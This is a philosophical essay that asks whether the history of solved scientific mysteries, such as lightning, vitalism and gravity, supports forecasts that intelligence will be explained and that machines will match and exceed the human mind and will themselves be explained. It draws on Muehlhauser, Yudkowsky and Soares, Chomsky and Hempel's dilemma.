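# Does the history of solved mysteries show that machine intelligence will be achieved and explained?

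## The argument and its three conclusions

People once thought that lightning, disease and life could not be explained in terms of ordinary physical parts, but scientists later explained all three in those terms. Some writers infer that intelligence will be explained in the same way, and that machines will therefore eventually match and exceed the human mind. This track-record argument appears mostly in writing about the dangers of AI, where writers use it to persuade readers that machine intelligence is a real prospect.

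The argument tends to merge three separate conclusions. The first is that scientists will explain natural intelligence, the kind brains have. The second is that machines will reach and pass the human level. The third is that somebody will explain those machines. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and a reader may have good grounds for one but poor grounds for another.

### How its advocates put it

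Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI), gave a short version of the argument in 2013. *Superstition in Retreat*, a chapter of his ebook *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, describes how scientific explanations replaced supernatural ones. Physics explained the motion of the planets, germs and viruses explained disease, biochemistry replaced the idea of a life force, and neuropsychology explained mental illness. Muehlhauser sums up the lesson with a line from the comedian Tim Minchin: "Every mystery ever solved has turned out to be . . . not magic." The chapter argues that magical thinking survives only on subjects people don't yet understand, including intelligence.

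The chapter then turns to machines. Muehlhauser writes that AI "must come, if scientific progress continues", because intelligence runs on information processing and the human brain is not the only thing that can process information. This reason is a claim about what intelligence is. It does not come from the list of solved mysteries, and someone could accept it without knowing any history. A commenter on the book's discussion page complained, with some justice, that the meaning of "must" was unclear. The word could mean that nothing in nature prevents AI, or that AI is virtually certain to come.

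Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, make a similar case in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* argues that human brains show intelligence is physically possible, so engineers can probably build an intelligent machine eventually. They write that anyone who argues this way speaks "from the peak of a mountain of similar-sounding guesses" that scientists and engineers have vindicated over the centuries. In their view, this record fails to impress people because nobody alive remembers how baffling fire or biochemistry used to be, so solved problems feel as if they had always been ordinary and only today's unsolved ones feel deep. Lord Kelvin, for example, thought living things were infinitely beyond the science of his day.

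Their record mixes things people have explained with things people have built. It includes astronomy because people explained the stars, though nobody has built one, and chess because people built a machine that plays it. All of Muehlhauser's examples are mysteries that people explained. A record of explanations bears most directly on the first conclusion, and a record of engineers reproducing what nature does bears on the second.

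Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on more than history. On another page of the supplement, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they say that intelligence is "probably" understandable in principle and give four reasons. The first is the poor record of claims that something is beyond understanding. Another is that intelligence shows regularities. The brains that evolved while people were chipping handaxes went on to invent nuclear reactors, with more or less the same genes, which suggests some common machinery rather than a separate trick for each task. They also point to a gap in our knowledge that looks fillable. A person's mother predicts that person better than the best formal models of brains do, so there must be structure in human psychology that nobody has yet written down. Finally, researchers have already made some progress, for instance in defining exactly what it means for one hypothesis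 to be simpler than another.

### Mystery as a state of knowledge

Yudkowsky had tried to explain the historical pattern in a 2007 essay, *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*. The main example is *élan vital*, the life force that some thinkers used to explain the difference between living and dead matter. Saying that *élan vital* moves the hand feels like an answer, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether a moving hand will give off heat or absorb it, because the phrase fits every possible observation. Yudkowsky argues that the believers mistook a gap in their own knowledge for a substance in the world. In the essay's terms, ignorance is in the map, not in the territory. The 2025 supplement illustrates this with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The onlooker's ignorance is a fact about the onlooker, since the coin has already landed one way or the other.

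The philosopher Patricia Churchland had made the point earlier, against colleagues who considered consciousness uniquely hard to explain. In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Churchland (1996) describes it as a textbook fallacy to conclude from science's limited understanding of a phenomenon that science can never explain it. Adding "I cannot imagine how anyone could explain it" does not help, since this only adds a fact about the speaker's psychology. For example, an unfamiliar rapping in the woods at night might have an ordinary cause, such as a raccoon gnawing on the compost bin.

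If Churchland and Yudkowsky are right, the sense that intelligence is too strange for mechanism is no evidence that it really is. This helps the track-record argument, because it takes away one common reason for resisting it. But it helps less than one might think. The coin under the hand shows heads or tails even if nobody ever lifts the hand. Intelligence could likewise have a perfectly ordinary explanation that no one finds, because the work is too long, or because human minds are not equipped to grasp the answer. Philosophers call the latter possibility cognitive closure, and Vlerick and Boudry (2017) name Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn among the authors who have argued for it. A believer in cognitive closure can accept that mystery is always a fact about the observer, and add that some observers are stuck with it. (Some philosophers would resist even that much.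 Demircioğlu gives the name "de re mysterianism" to the thesis that consciousness is mysterious and does not merely appear so.)

Yudkowsky offers the map-and-territory point as a fully general explanation of why people are repeatedly shocked when a mysterious question gets a non-mysterious answer. It explains the shock but not why the answers were found, and a forecast that the next answer will be found depends on knowing why the earlier ones were. Churchland's rule applies in both directions, so the fact that nobody understands something does not imply that nobody ever will, nor that somebody will.

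### The terms

In this argument, a mystery is a phenomenon that people can observe but nobody can yet explain, and the explanation sought is mechanistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports a broadly accepted minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it. A mechanistic explanation therefore identifies the parts, what each one does, and how their arrangement produces the phenomenon. One of the entry's examples is the greenhouse effect. The sun emits visible and ultraviolet light, which passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth. The warmed Earth emits infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb it, which keeps the heat in.

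Physicalism is the claim that everything that exists, minds included, is physical or is wholly determined by the physical facts. The encyclopedia's entry on physicalism compares it to the ancient philosopher Thales's thesis that everything is water. Physicalism makes the first conclusion more plausible but doesn't establish it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, use a car's differential to show why. The differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds while a single shaft drives both. If someone asks how it works, an answer about quantum fields is true but at the wrong level, because they wanted to know about the gears. Similarly, a person could be certain that the brain obeys physics and still have no idea how it plans a journey.

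Induction is reasoning from what people have observed to what they have not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* describes the problem of induction as what to believe about the future when knowledge covers only the past and present. An inductive argument can have true premises and a false conclusion, however long the record of past cases.

"Intelligence" here means the performance of certain tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compare the word with "engine". A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common internally, but all are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that does the work of intelligence is intelligent, and they divide that work into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about some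 outcomes and not others). The chess program Stockfish, for example, steers chessboards towards checkmate whatever its opponent tries. Muehlhauser's definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", is similar but puts more emphasis on breadth. Neither definition mentions conscious experience. A functional explanation describes how a system performs such tasks, and whether it would leave experience unexplained is a separate question, known as the hard problem of consciousness.

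A machine is at the human level when it performs the whole range of mental tasks about as well as capable people do, and at a superhuman level when it performs them better. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was superhuman at chess but met neither definition because it could do nothing else.

### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

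1. Many phenomena that informed people held to be beyond mechanism later received mechanistic explanations.
2. Intelligence resembles those phenomena in the respects that made them explicable.
3. So, by induction, scientists will find a mechanistic explanation of natural intelligence. (This is the first conclusion.)
4. People can and will build machines that do the work that brains do, and nothing holds such machines at the human level.
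5. So machines will reach and pass the human level. (This is the second conclusion.)

Step 1 is a question for historians. Step 2 gets the least attention, but much of the argument depends on it, because a long record of solved cases is weak evidence about a new case that differs from them in a relevant way. The point about handaxes and reactors is best read as support for this step: fire could be explained partly because it burned in similar ways in many places, and intelligence also recurs.

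Step 4 combines four claims: that the brain's work does not depend on its particular material, that engineers can reproduce that work, that they will persist until they do, and that human performance is not a ceiling. Muehlhauser asserts the claim about material, makes persistence a condition ("if scientific progress continues"), and dismisses the idea of a ceiling as a relic of magical thinking. *Will AI Succeed?* addresses the claim about material on logical grounds. It argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some aspect of cognition is not computable (that no step-by-step procedure can carry it out), and that no such proof has won general acceptance, so there is no logical reason to think that AI will not eventually match human intelligence. This is a fair reply to someone who says machine intelligence is impossible, but it gives little support to the claim that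 machine intelligence will be achieved. The lack of a disproof is itself a kind of ignorance, so Churchland's warning about using ignorance as a premise applies here.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the order the steps suggest, in which people must explain intelligence before they can build it. In *Special Behavior*, they reason from the brain's existence to physical possibility to engineering, without using step 3. They also address how people could build superhuman AI without understanding intelligence, replying that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and that AI developers have also come far without much understanding. So step 5 can rest on step 4 alone, and doubting that anyone will ever explain the brain is not in itself a reason to doubt that machine intelligence will be achieved.

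### Building without understanding

Training makes this possible. An artificial neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters, together with fixed rules of arithmetic for combining them with an input. To train a language model, engineers start with parameters that do nothing useful and feed in a passage of text with the next word hidden. The arithmetic turns the passage into a long series of intermediate numbers, the activations, and finally into a probability for every possible next word. A program scores the output by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true word. Scoring by the bare probability would favour overconfidence. If a word comes next 80% of the time, an output of 100% would score 0.8 on average and an output of 80% only 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). With the logarithm, an output that gave zero probability to the true word receives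 an infinite penalty, and an output of 80% scores best on average. The program then calculates for each parameter whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have improved the score, and shifts every parameter a little in the better direction. Engineers run this procedure, called gradient descent, over enormous quantities of text, and nobody decides what a given parameter should be or what it is for.

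Deep Blue's engineers, by contrast, wrote it by hand. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, they could have explained the full meaning of every number in it, because they would not have added a part without knowing what it did. The makers of a trained network know its architecture, data and training rule, but these do not explain why the finished system gives one answer and not another. The French AI safety centre CeSIA likewise teaches that people know how to train models but cannot always explain a model's behaviour afterwards.

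The third conclusion therefore does not follow from the other two. It needs a premise of its own:

6. The machines that people build will themselves be open to mechanistic explanation, and someone will do the explaining.
7. So somebody will explain the machines. (This is the third conclusion.)

Even a complete science of natural intelligence would not settle step 6. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think intelligence can be understood, accept that ChatGPT could remain hard to understand after decades of study, because the machinery behind a single behaviour might recur in a thousand different places inside it. They compare it to a burning log. Chemists know what fire is and why it happens, but they may never be able to predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float west.

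Researchers in interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, disagree about how far it can go, and some have changed their minds. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he had moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that such networks were inscrutable black boxes, and says that this changed. On his account, trained networks look like another entry in the track record of things people called unknowable until somebody looked inside. Whether they belong in that record is the same question as in step 2, applied to trained networks.

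### What it takes to license a forecast

To say that the record "licenses" a forecast can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest conclusion is that the evidence raises the forecast's probability. If H is the hypothesis and E the evidence, this requires only that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, be greater than P(H), the probability of H without E. A stronger conclusion is that the evidence makes H likely, so that P(H | E) exceeds one half or some higher threshold. *Confirmation Theory*, an encyclopedia article, illustrates the difference with a fair coin. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of 1,000 heads in a row doubles but remains negligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation uses the example of a test for a disease that one person in a thousand has. The test detects 99% of real cases but also gives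 a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of disease about nineteenfold, from 0.1% to just under 2%, so the patient is still almost certainly healthy.

Past successes in explaining things could be evidence about intelligence in the way that the positive test is evidence of the disease. Almost any resemblance between the cases would let the record raise the probability of the first conclusion. Whether the record makes that conclusion likely depends on how close the resemblance is and how probable the conclusion was beforehand, and neither Muehlhauser nor the team of Yudkowsky and Soares gives a number for either. Muehlhauser's "must", on its stronger reading, claims more than the "probably" that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for the machines.

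The record of solved mysteries gives very little basis for predicting when machine intelligence will be achieved. Some mysteries were solved quickly, and others, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede, took hundreds of years. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* they recall the physicist Leo Szilard, the first person to foresee nuclear chain reactions, whose 1939 letter warned the United States about nuclear weapons. Szilard was right that the weapon was possible and that it would matter, but he had no way to know that the first test was six years away.

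## What became of the old mysteries

Scientists have explained most of the old mysteries that the track-record argument relies on, but in different ways. Some turned out to involve only familiar parts. Others stayed unsolved until physicists added something new to their theories. In a few cases the thing people were trying to explain did not exist, and a few mysteries are still open.

| Outcome | Case | What happened |
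| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced to parts already known | Lightning | In 1752 experimenters following Benjamin Franklin's proposal drew sparks from thunderclouds and showed that lightning is ordinary electricity. |
| | Heat | In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work produces a given amount of heat. By 1860 Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell had derived the behaviour of gases from moving molecules. |
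| | Infectious disease | Robert Koch traced anthrax (1876) and tuberculosis (1882) to bacteria, which microscopists had first seen in the 1670s. |
| | Heredity | In 1944 Oswald Avery's group showed that DNA, which chemists had known since 1869, carries hereditary traits in bacteria. James Watson and Francis Crick published its structure in 1953. |
| Settled by new physics | Gravity | Isaac Newton published a law of gravity in 1687. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of spacetime. |
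| | Electricity and magnetism | Maxwell united them in a theory of fields in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz produced the waves it predicted in the late 1880s. |
| | The chemical bond | Linus Pauling and others explained it in the 1920s and 1930s, using the new quantum mechanics. |
| | The Sun's energy | Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that the Sun turns hydrogen into helium, and Hans Bethe worked out the nuclear reactions in 1939. |
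| Dissolved | Phlogiston | In the 1770s and 1780s Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning things take up oxygen and do not give off a fire-substance. |
| | Witchcraft | Educated people gradually stopped believing in it. In 1735 the British Parliament stopped treating it as a real crime. |
| | The vital force | It lost support slowly, between the early nineteenth century and the 1950s. |
| Still open | The origin of life | Stanley Miller made amino acids from simple gases in 1953, but chemists have no agreed route from such molecules to a living cell. |
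| | General anaesthesia | Surgeons have used it since 1846. Pharmacologists know many of the proteins that the drugs act on, but do not agree on how this removes consciousness. |

Some of these entries could be classified differently. The label "already known" is questionable for the molecules that explain heat, because physicists argued about whether molecules were real for decades after Maxwell. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2009), in *The Mysteries of Nature*, recalls Henri Poincaré's remark that people adopt the molecular theory of gases only because they are familiar with billiards. Physicists accepted that molecules were real after Einstein's work on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid. The dissolved cases are also less final than they look, because only a supposed cause was discarded. Lavoisier got rid of phlogiston, but fire still needed an explanation, which oxygen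 supplied. Similarly, the sick children and dead cattle blamed on witchcraft were real. Intelligence itself can hardly dissolve, because people visibly perform the tasks that define it, though some supposed cause of it might.

The search for the Sun's energy source shows that a mystery can have a physical explanation that depends on something not yet discovered. Nineteenth-century physicists, including Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun could shine by slowly shrinking under its own weight. This would have lasted some tens of millions of years, but geologists thought the Earth was much older than that. A believer in mechanism in 1890 would have been right that the Sun's heat had a physical source but wrong about what it was, because nobody yet knew of nuclear reactions. Kelvin did allow that there might be sources of energy still unknown.

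The table doesn't give a success rate, since it lists famous cases and famous mysteries are mostly solved ones.

### What the vitalists believed

Advocates of the track-record argument rely heavily on vitalism, which they usually describe as a single mistake, the belief in a special force that only living things have. The historian Charles Wolfe calls vitalism a "notoriously deceptive term", and in *Vitalism in early modern medical and philosophical thought* he suggests keeping the word for theories that treat the difference between living and non-living matter as crucial. People who held such theories disagreed about almost everything else.

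Vitalists in seventeenth-century England disagreed about whether matter could be alive. Szántó (2015) explains in *Vitalistic Approaches to Life in Early Modern England* that the philosopher Henry More thought matter had no life, perception or motion of its own. More therefore supposed that an immaterial Spirit of Nature pervaded the universe and steered matter wherever mechanical causes were not enough. Margaret Cavendish believed that matter needed no outside spirit because it could itself sense and know. Her example was opium, which "will act very wisely in Sleeping". Historians call both More and Cavendish vitalists, although More was closer to the strict mechanists than to Cavendish on whether matter alone is alive.

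Among physicians, Jan Baptist van Helmont (1579–1644) held that an internal agent, the archeus, generates and governs the body. It has God-given knowledge of how to proceed, and it assigns a lesser archeus to each organ. Around 1700 Georg Ernst Stahl confined the vital principle to organisms, and later vitalists did the same. The first people to call themselves vitalists were doctors at Montpellier in the later eighteenth century. Wolfe finds that they mostly tried to describe what a living body does as an organised whole, without appealing to an extra force.

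Nobody found More's Spirit of Nature, but most biologists would now accept some form of the Montpellier doctors' idea that life is a matter of organisation. Organisation is part of what a mechanistic explanation describes, so it is too simple to say that mechanism defeated vitalism.

Vitalism also kept coming back. Szántó, drawing on the historian of science Georges Canguilhem, contrasts it with phlogiston, which no sensible scientist tried to revive. In the early 1890s, the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete but smaller larva. Driesch could not see how a machine could do this, since half a machine does not rebuild itself into a whole one, and he concluded that a non-material agent directs development. Even the phrase *élan vital*, which Yudkowsky uses for the vitalists' force, dates from a 1907 book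 by the philosopher Henri Bergson.

### Kelvin's "hitherto"

The advocates' favourite quotation comes from an essay in a collection Kelvin published in 1894, where he describes the influence of life on matter as "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky's *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* presents this as reverence for a mystery. But "hitherto" means "until now", and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether Kelvin was leaving room for later science to succeed. Somebody replied that "infinitely" leaves no such room, and pointed to Kelvin's next sentence, which calls the powers of living things "infinitely different from any possible result of the fortuitous concourse of atoms".

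The reply is right that this sentence is stronger, since "any possible result" has no time limit. However, Kelvin rules out only that atoms colliding by chance could produce, say, generation after generation of plants from one seed. Biologists agree, because a seed's growth depends on the way its molecules are organised, which it inherits. So in this passage Kelvin fairly reports the science of the time and denies that chance is enough, but he doesn't predict that science would fail. He is also right to doubt there that the animal body is a heat engine, because muscles turn chemical energy into motion without turning it into heat first.

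Kelvin was nonetheless a vitalist. He wrote in 1852 that animals can apply forces directly to particles inside their bodies by an act of will, and late in life he welcomed what he took to be biologists' return to "a vital principle". He was wrong about vitalism, but the passage people usually quote is not a clear example of a great scientist declaring a question closed forever.

### Wöhler's urea

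In the usual story, vitalism ended in 1828, when the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, without a living thing. "A single experiment in 1828 destroyed the theory of Vitalism", according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Vital Force*. Yudkowsky's essay calls the synthesis a major blow to vitalism. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it was the first time chemistry had duplicated a product of biology, though they concede in a note that some historians give it a relatively small role.

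Kelvin's essay appeared more than sixty years after the synthesis, which is itself a reason to be suspicious. *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry* (Ramberg, 2000) traces how the story arose. In 1824 Wöhler had already made oxalic acid, which occurs naturally in rhubarb, and had noticed unidentified white crystals alongside it. In 1828 he identified the crystals as urea. They appeared whenever he tried to make ammonium cyanate, which in theory should be a salt, and urea is nothing like a salt. Wöhler wrote excitedly to his former teacher Jakob Berzelius that he could make urea without a kidney. But he had set out to test whether the same elements in the same proportions could form two different substances, which chemists now call isomers. His paper does not mention any consequence for vitalism.

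Other chemists didn't announce one either. Berzelius congratulated Wöhler and remarked on how strangely the salt had disappeared. Nine years later, in a textbook's twenty-six-page introduction to organic chemistry, he described a vital force lying entirely outside the inorganic elements and didn't mention urea. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was truly organic. Wöhler himself saw that a vitalist could also object that his ingredients came originally from organic material and that something organic had survived in them. Later historians argued for decades about whether this objection holds, since other chemists had prepared the same ingredients from minerals.

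The story that Wöhler's synthesis of urea was a decisive experiment first appeared in print in the 1840s, in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry, though Kopp claimed only that Wöhler had removed the boundary between organic and inorganic compounds. Hermann Kolbe put the story into a textbook in 1854. In 1931 a popular history by Bernard Jaffe portrayed Wöhler as a crusader who tried again and again to refute the vital force until "the miracle happened". Ramberg surveyed thirty-three American textbooks published between 1922 and 1996 and found the urea synthesis in thirty of them. He suggests that chemists liked having a founding moment for their discipline, and that German chemists liked having a German one.

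The story's logic is also flawed. Making an organic compound in a flask disproves the claim that only a vital force can make such compounds, but it doesn't prove that there is no vital force. A vitalist could hold that chemistry makes single substances while something more is needed to build and run an organism. In the 1960s the historian Timothy Lipman showed that chemists of Wöhler's time drew this distinction, between "organic" substances and "organized" bodies. Lipman and John Brooke both concluded that vitalism was a cluster of beliefs that varied from one scientist to the next, so no single experiment could have refuted it.

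Scientists gave up vitalism slowly. Newton's mechanics describes how bodies respond to forces but does not specify which forces exist, so nineteenth-century scientists could add a vital or nervous force without contradicting it. Physiologists studying living bodies kept finding ordinary chemistry, which counted against such forces. In 1897, for example, Eduard Buchner fermented sugar with cell-free juice pressed from yeast. According to *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011), the philosopher David Papineau argues that the evidence that physical causes are enough became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth century.

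This makes vitalism a better example for the track-record argument in one respect, because more than a century of failed searching is stronger evidence than one experiment. It also means that the vitalists were not simply worshipping their own ignorance. Some of them made claims that evidence could damage, as readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out: a theory cannot both fit every observation and suffer a major blow from urea. (Whether the vitalists thought life had a further side that no account of its functions could reach is a separate matter, and it bears on the comparison with consciousness.)

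### Newton and the end of the machine

Muehlhauser's list of solved mysteries includes the motion of the planets. Chomsky thinks the same episode was a defeat for mechanism.

Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries held what historians call the mechanical philosophy, the belief that the world is a machine whose parts move one another only by touching. For them, understanding something meant having a mechanical model of it that a craftsman could in principle build. Galileo rejected the traditional theories of the tides because nobody could reproduce them with artificial devices. But Descartes thought that mechanism explained only the material world and not the mind. His main evidence was that people use language in ways that suit a situation but are not caused by it.

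Newton's gravity acts across empty space, so it did not fit the view that bodies move one another only by contact. Christiaan Huygens called the idea an absurdity, and Gottfried Leibniz accused Newton of bringing back the occult forces that science had just got rid of. Newton largely agreed with them. He wrote that action at a distance was "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it, and he looked for a mechanical cause until the end of his life. He never found one, so he claimed only that gravity exists, that it follows the laws he had stated, and that those laws account for the motions of the planets and the sea.

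According to Chomsky, scientists eventually lowered their goal from an intelligible world to intelligible theories, which people can state, calculate with and test even if nobody can picture how the world behaves that way. The "hard problems" of the seventeenth century, he writes, "were not solved; rather abandoned". In his view, Newton did away with the idea of the physical world as a machine but left the idea of a separate mind untouched, contrary to the usual account that science expelled the ghost from the machine.

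Chemistry has a similar history. In the eighteenth century Joseph Black advised chemists to accept chemical affinity as a first principle, as Newton had accepted gravity, and to build up a body of laws before trying to explain them. They did so with great success, but for a long time nobody could derive the laws from physics. In the 1920s a Nobel Prize-winning chemist dismissed talk about the real nature of chemical bonds as "twaddle". The two sciences came together only when quantum theory replaced the old physics. Chomsky argues that chemistry could never have been reduced to the old physics because that physics was wrong. He suspects that brain science may be in the same position, and may have to change before the mind can be reduced to it.

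General relativity removed action at a distance, but that does not seem enough to vindicate the mechanical philosophy. *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020), a blog post, argues that Newton's critics were right and Newton merely lacked the concepts, because matter warps the spacetime around it and the effect spreads at the speed of light. But curved spacetime is not a machine that Galileo's craftsman could build, and Chomsky, in Landau's *An interview with Noam Chomsky*, lists it among the radical departures from the mechanical philosophy. The post also says that quantum mechanics soon called that philosophy into question again.

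A better reply concedes that Newton gave no mechanism for gravity but argues that he still explained it. A review in *American Scientist* notes that Newton and Lavoisier both argued that their theories, backed by quantitative work, should be sufficient to account for the phenomena. Astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the return of Halley's comet in 1758 and to find Neptune in 1846. Newton's gravity does show two of Yudkowsky's signs of a fake explanation, since it is a force with no moving parts and it still seemed mysterious after Newton announced it. But it doesn't show the first sign on the list, which is that an explanation stops curiosity without helping anyone predict what will happen. If the first sign is the one that matters, gravity was a real explanation from the start.

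I think Chomsky is right about what the mechanical philosophers wanted and did not get. They did get lawful, testable explanations, which kept succeeding after the picture of the world as a machine had failed. His history also does not support the view that the mind is too strange for science. He concludes from it that we need not worry if we cannot conceive how a brain produces thought, because physicists could not conceive of gravity either.

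### Hempel's dilemma

Over the centuries, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people have variously required a mechanism to involve contact action, determinism, mathematical treatment, attraction and repulsion, or the transfer of energy. If we call whatever explanation succeeds "mechanistic", then mechanism's unbroken record is true by definition and is not evidence of anything.

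An obvious remedy is to say that the old mysteries received *physical* explanations. The philosopher Carl Hempel found a difficulty with this in 1980. He was discussing the claim that the language of physics can serve for all of science, and he asked which physics was meant. It could not be the physics of the eighteenth century, which included a heat-substance called caloric fluid that does not exist. Nor could it be today's, which will no doubt change too. Philosophers have since turned the point against physicalism, and Daniel Stoljar, in *Hempel's Dilemma*, sets it out as an argument with three premises:

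1. If "physical" means whatever current physics describes, physicalism is false, because current physics is incomplete.
2. If "physical" means whatever an ideal, finished physics would describe, nobody knows what physicalism says.
3. "Physical" must mean one or the other.

History illustrates the dilemma. Someone who claimed in 1890 that the physics of the day would explain every mystery would have been wrong, because it could not explain the Sun or the chemical bond. Anyone who makes the same claim about current physics assumes that physics has stopped changing. The claim that some future physics will explain every mystery is nearly empty, since physicists can add whatever they need, as they did with gravity. Gyenis (2025) notes in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* that a future physics might include mental things among its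 basic ingredients. An explanation of the mind in those terms would count as physical, but it would hardly be what advocates of the track-record argument mean.

One of several ways to resist is to defend current physics, as Bokulich (2011) does in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*. Bokulich argues that future discoveries will not matter to mental processes, because these fall well inside the range of conditions that physicists already understand. This is plausible, since brains are warm, wet and slow-moving compared with the places where physicists expect surprises. But the claim has to rest on evidence about brains and the reach of present theories, rather than on the list of old mysteries, because later discoveries in physics did matter to some of those.

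Stoljar rejects the third premise. Medieval physicists believed that a thrower gives a stone "impetus", which keeps it moving. Impetus appears in no current theory and will not appear in a true final one, since nothing has it, and yet it is surely a physical property. So "physical" can't mean either "appears in current theory" or "appears in the true final theory". The example works against the dilemma as stated, but it leaves open what "physical" does mean, and it isn't obvious why impetus should count as physical and a vital force should not.

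Gyenis looks for something that survives changes of theory. Each theory groups regions of space and time by the observable content it assigns them. One theory *supervenes* on another if regions that match according to the second always match according to the first. For example, two rooms that match in every molecular detail also match in temperature. Gyenis argues that earlier theories in physics have supervened on later ones, which dropped the earlier particles and fluids but kept the distinctions. If today's theories of the mind supervene on today's physics, and today's physics supervenes on tomorrow's, then today's theories of the mind also supervene on tomorrow's physics, whatever it contains. I find this the most helpful of the replies, but someone who doubts physicalism will doubt that theories of the mind supervene on physics at all. Supervenience also means only that there is no mental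 difference without a physical one, which doesn't explain how a brain does anything.

### What the record supports

The track-record argument works better with the earlier definition of "mechanistic" in terms of organised parts and their activities, which fixes the form of the explanation and leaves open what the parts are. This definition avoids both halves of the dilemma, but it is too broad. Van Helmont's archeus, with its lesser archei stationed in the organs, is an organised system of parts. It fails as an explanation because the archeus already knows how to run a body, which is what needed explaining. The definition therefore needs a further condition, that no part already has the capacity being explained. Yudkowsky and Soares have much the same idea when they write that life runs on bits of machinery "that are not themselves lifelike".

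By this standard, eight of the thirteen cases in the table ended in a mechanistic explanation: lightning, heat, infectious disease, heredity, the chemical bond, the Sun, and, once scientists had abandoned phlogiston and the vital force, fire and the workings of living bodies. Witchcraft left no phenomenon of its own to explain, and two cases are still open. Physicists have excellent laws for the remaining two, gravity and electromagnetism, but these laws describe what components do rather than breaking a phenomenon down into components. Mechanistic explanations of other things use these laws.

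These exceptions weaken the argument less than Chomsky's history might suggest. Intelligence does not look like a basic force, because it belongs to brains, which have parts, and damage to particular parts takes away particular abilities. The most similar cases in this respect are heredity and the workings of living bodies, where scientists found the organised parts they were looking for, even though able people had expected them to fail. This supports the first conclusion, that scientists will explain natural intelligence, but not the stronger claim that they already know all the relevant parts and what they do, which is the mistake physicists made about the Sun.

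## Whether past success supports the next case

Philosophers of mind have also argued from the history of solved mysteries, mostly to defend physicalism rather than to forecast machine intelligence. They state more of their premises than Muehlhauser or Yudkowsky and Soares do, so it is easier to see which assumptions the inference depends on.

### The argument from past explanatory success

William Jaworski's textbook *Philosophy of Mind* has a very short version. Physical explanations have been better than non-physical ones in the past, so they will probably be best for the relation between mind and body too. A blog post on the book, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Mind-Body Physicalism (Part One)* (2011), adds the inductive premise that Jaworski leaves unstated:

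1. If one type of explanation has been superior to another across a broad range of subjects, it is likely to be superior on other subjects too.
2. Physical explanations have been superior to non-physical ones across a broad range of subjects.
3. The relation between mind and body is a subject that needs explaining.
4. So physical explanations are likely to be superior to non-physical ones there too.

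Jaworski supports the second premise with four cases. Three of them (the motions of the planets, life and mental illness) are also on Muehlhauser's list. The fourth is magnetism, which people supposedly once explained by spirits inside the magnets. The blog's author wonders whether anyone believed this. At least one person did, since Aristotle reports that Thales said the magnet has a soul because it moves iron.

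"Superior" is comparative, so this conclusion is weaker than the claim that scientists will explain the mind. Physical explanations of thought could be better than every alternative and still be poor, just as a weather forecaster who is right 55% of the time is better than one who is right half the time but still not much use.

The first premise is also too broad. Physics is better than theology at explaining storms, but nobody expects it to explain why there is no largest prime number. Past success supports the next case only if the new subject resembles the old ones, so the argument depends on how closely the mind resembles the subjects already explained. Philosophical Disquisitions asks too much of the dualist (someone who thinks the mind is not physical) by requiring them to show that the relation between mind and body is "completely disanalogous" to the earlier cases. If an antibiotic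 has cured a hundred bacterial infections, a doctor can still doubt that it will cure influenza because a virus causes influenza, without showing that influenza is different in every way.

Mental illness is the closest of Jaworski's cases to the mind itself. In 1913, Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the bacterium that causes syphilis in the brains of people who had died of general paresis, a common form of insanity at the time. Discoveries like this show that thinking depends on the brain, but because they explain a malfunction, they reveal much less about how a healthy brain thinks.

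The argument also combines two trends that Motsinger (2012) separates in *Physicalism and Evidence*. Physicists have never needed memories or preferences to explain how matter moves, which suggests that they never will. The physical sciences have also explained more and more, which suggests that they will eventually explain thought. A physicalist needs both trends, because physicists could always explain motion without referring to memories and still never explain memory.

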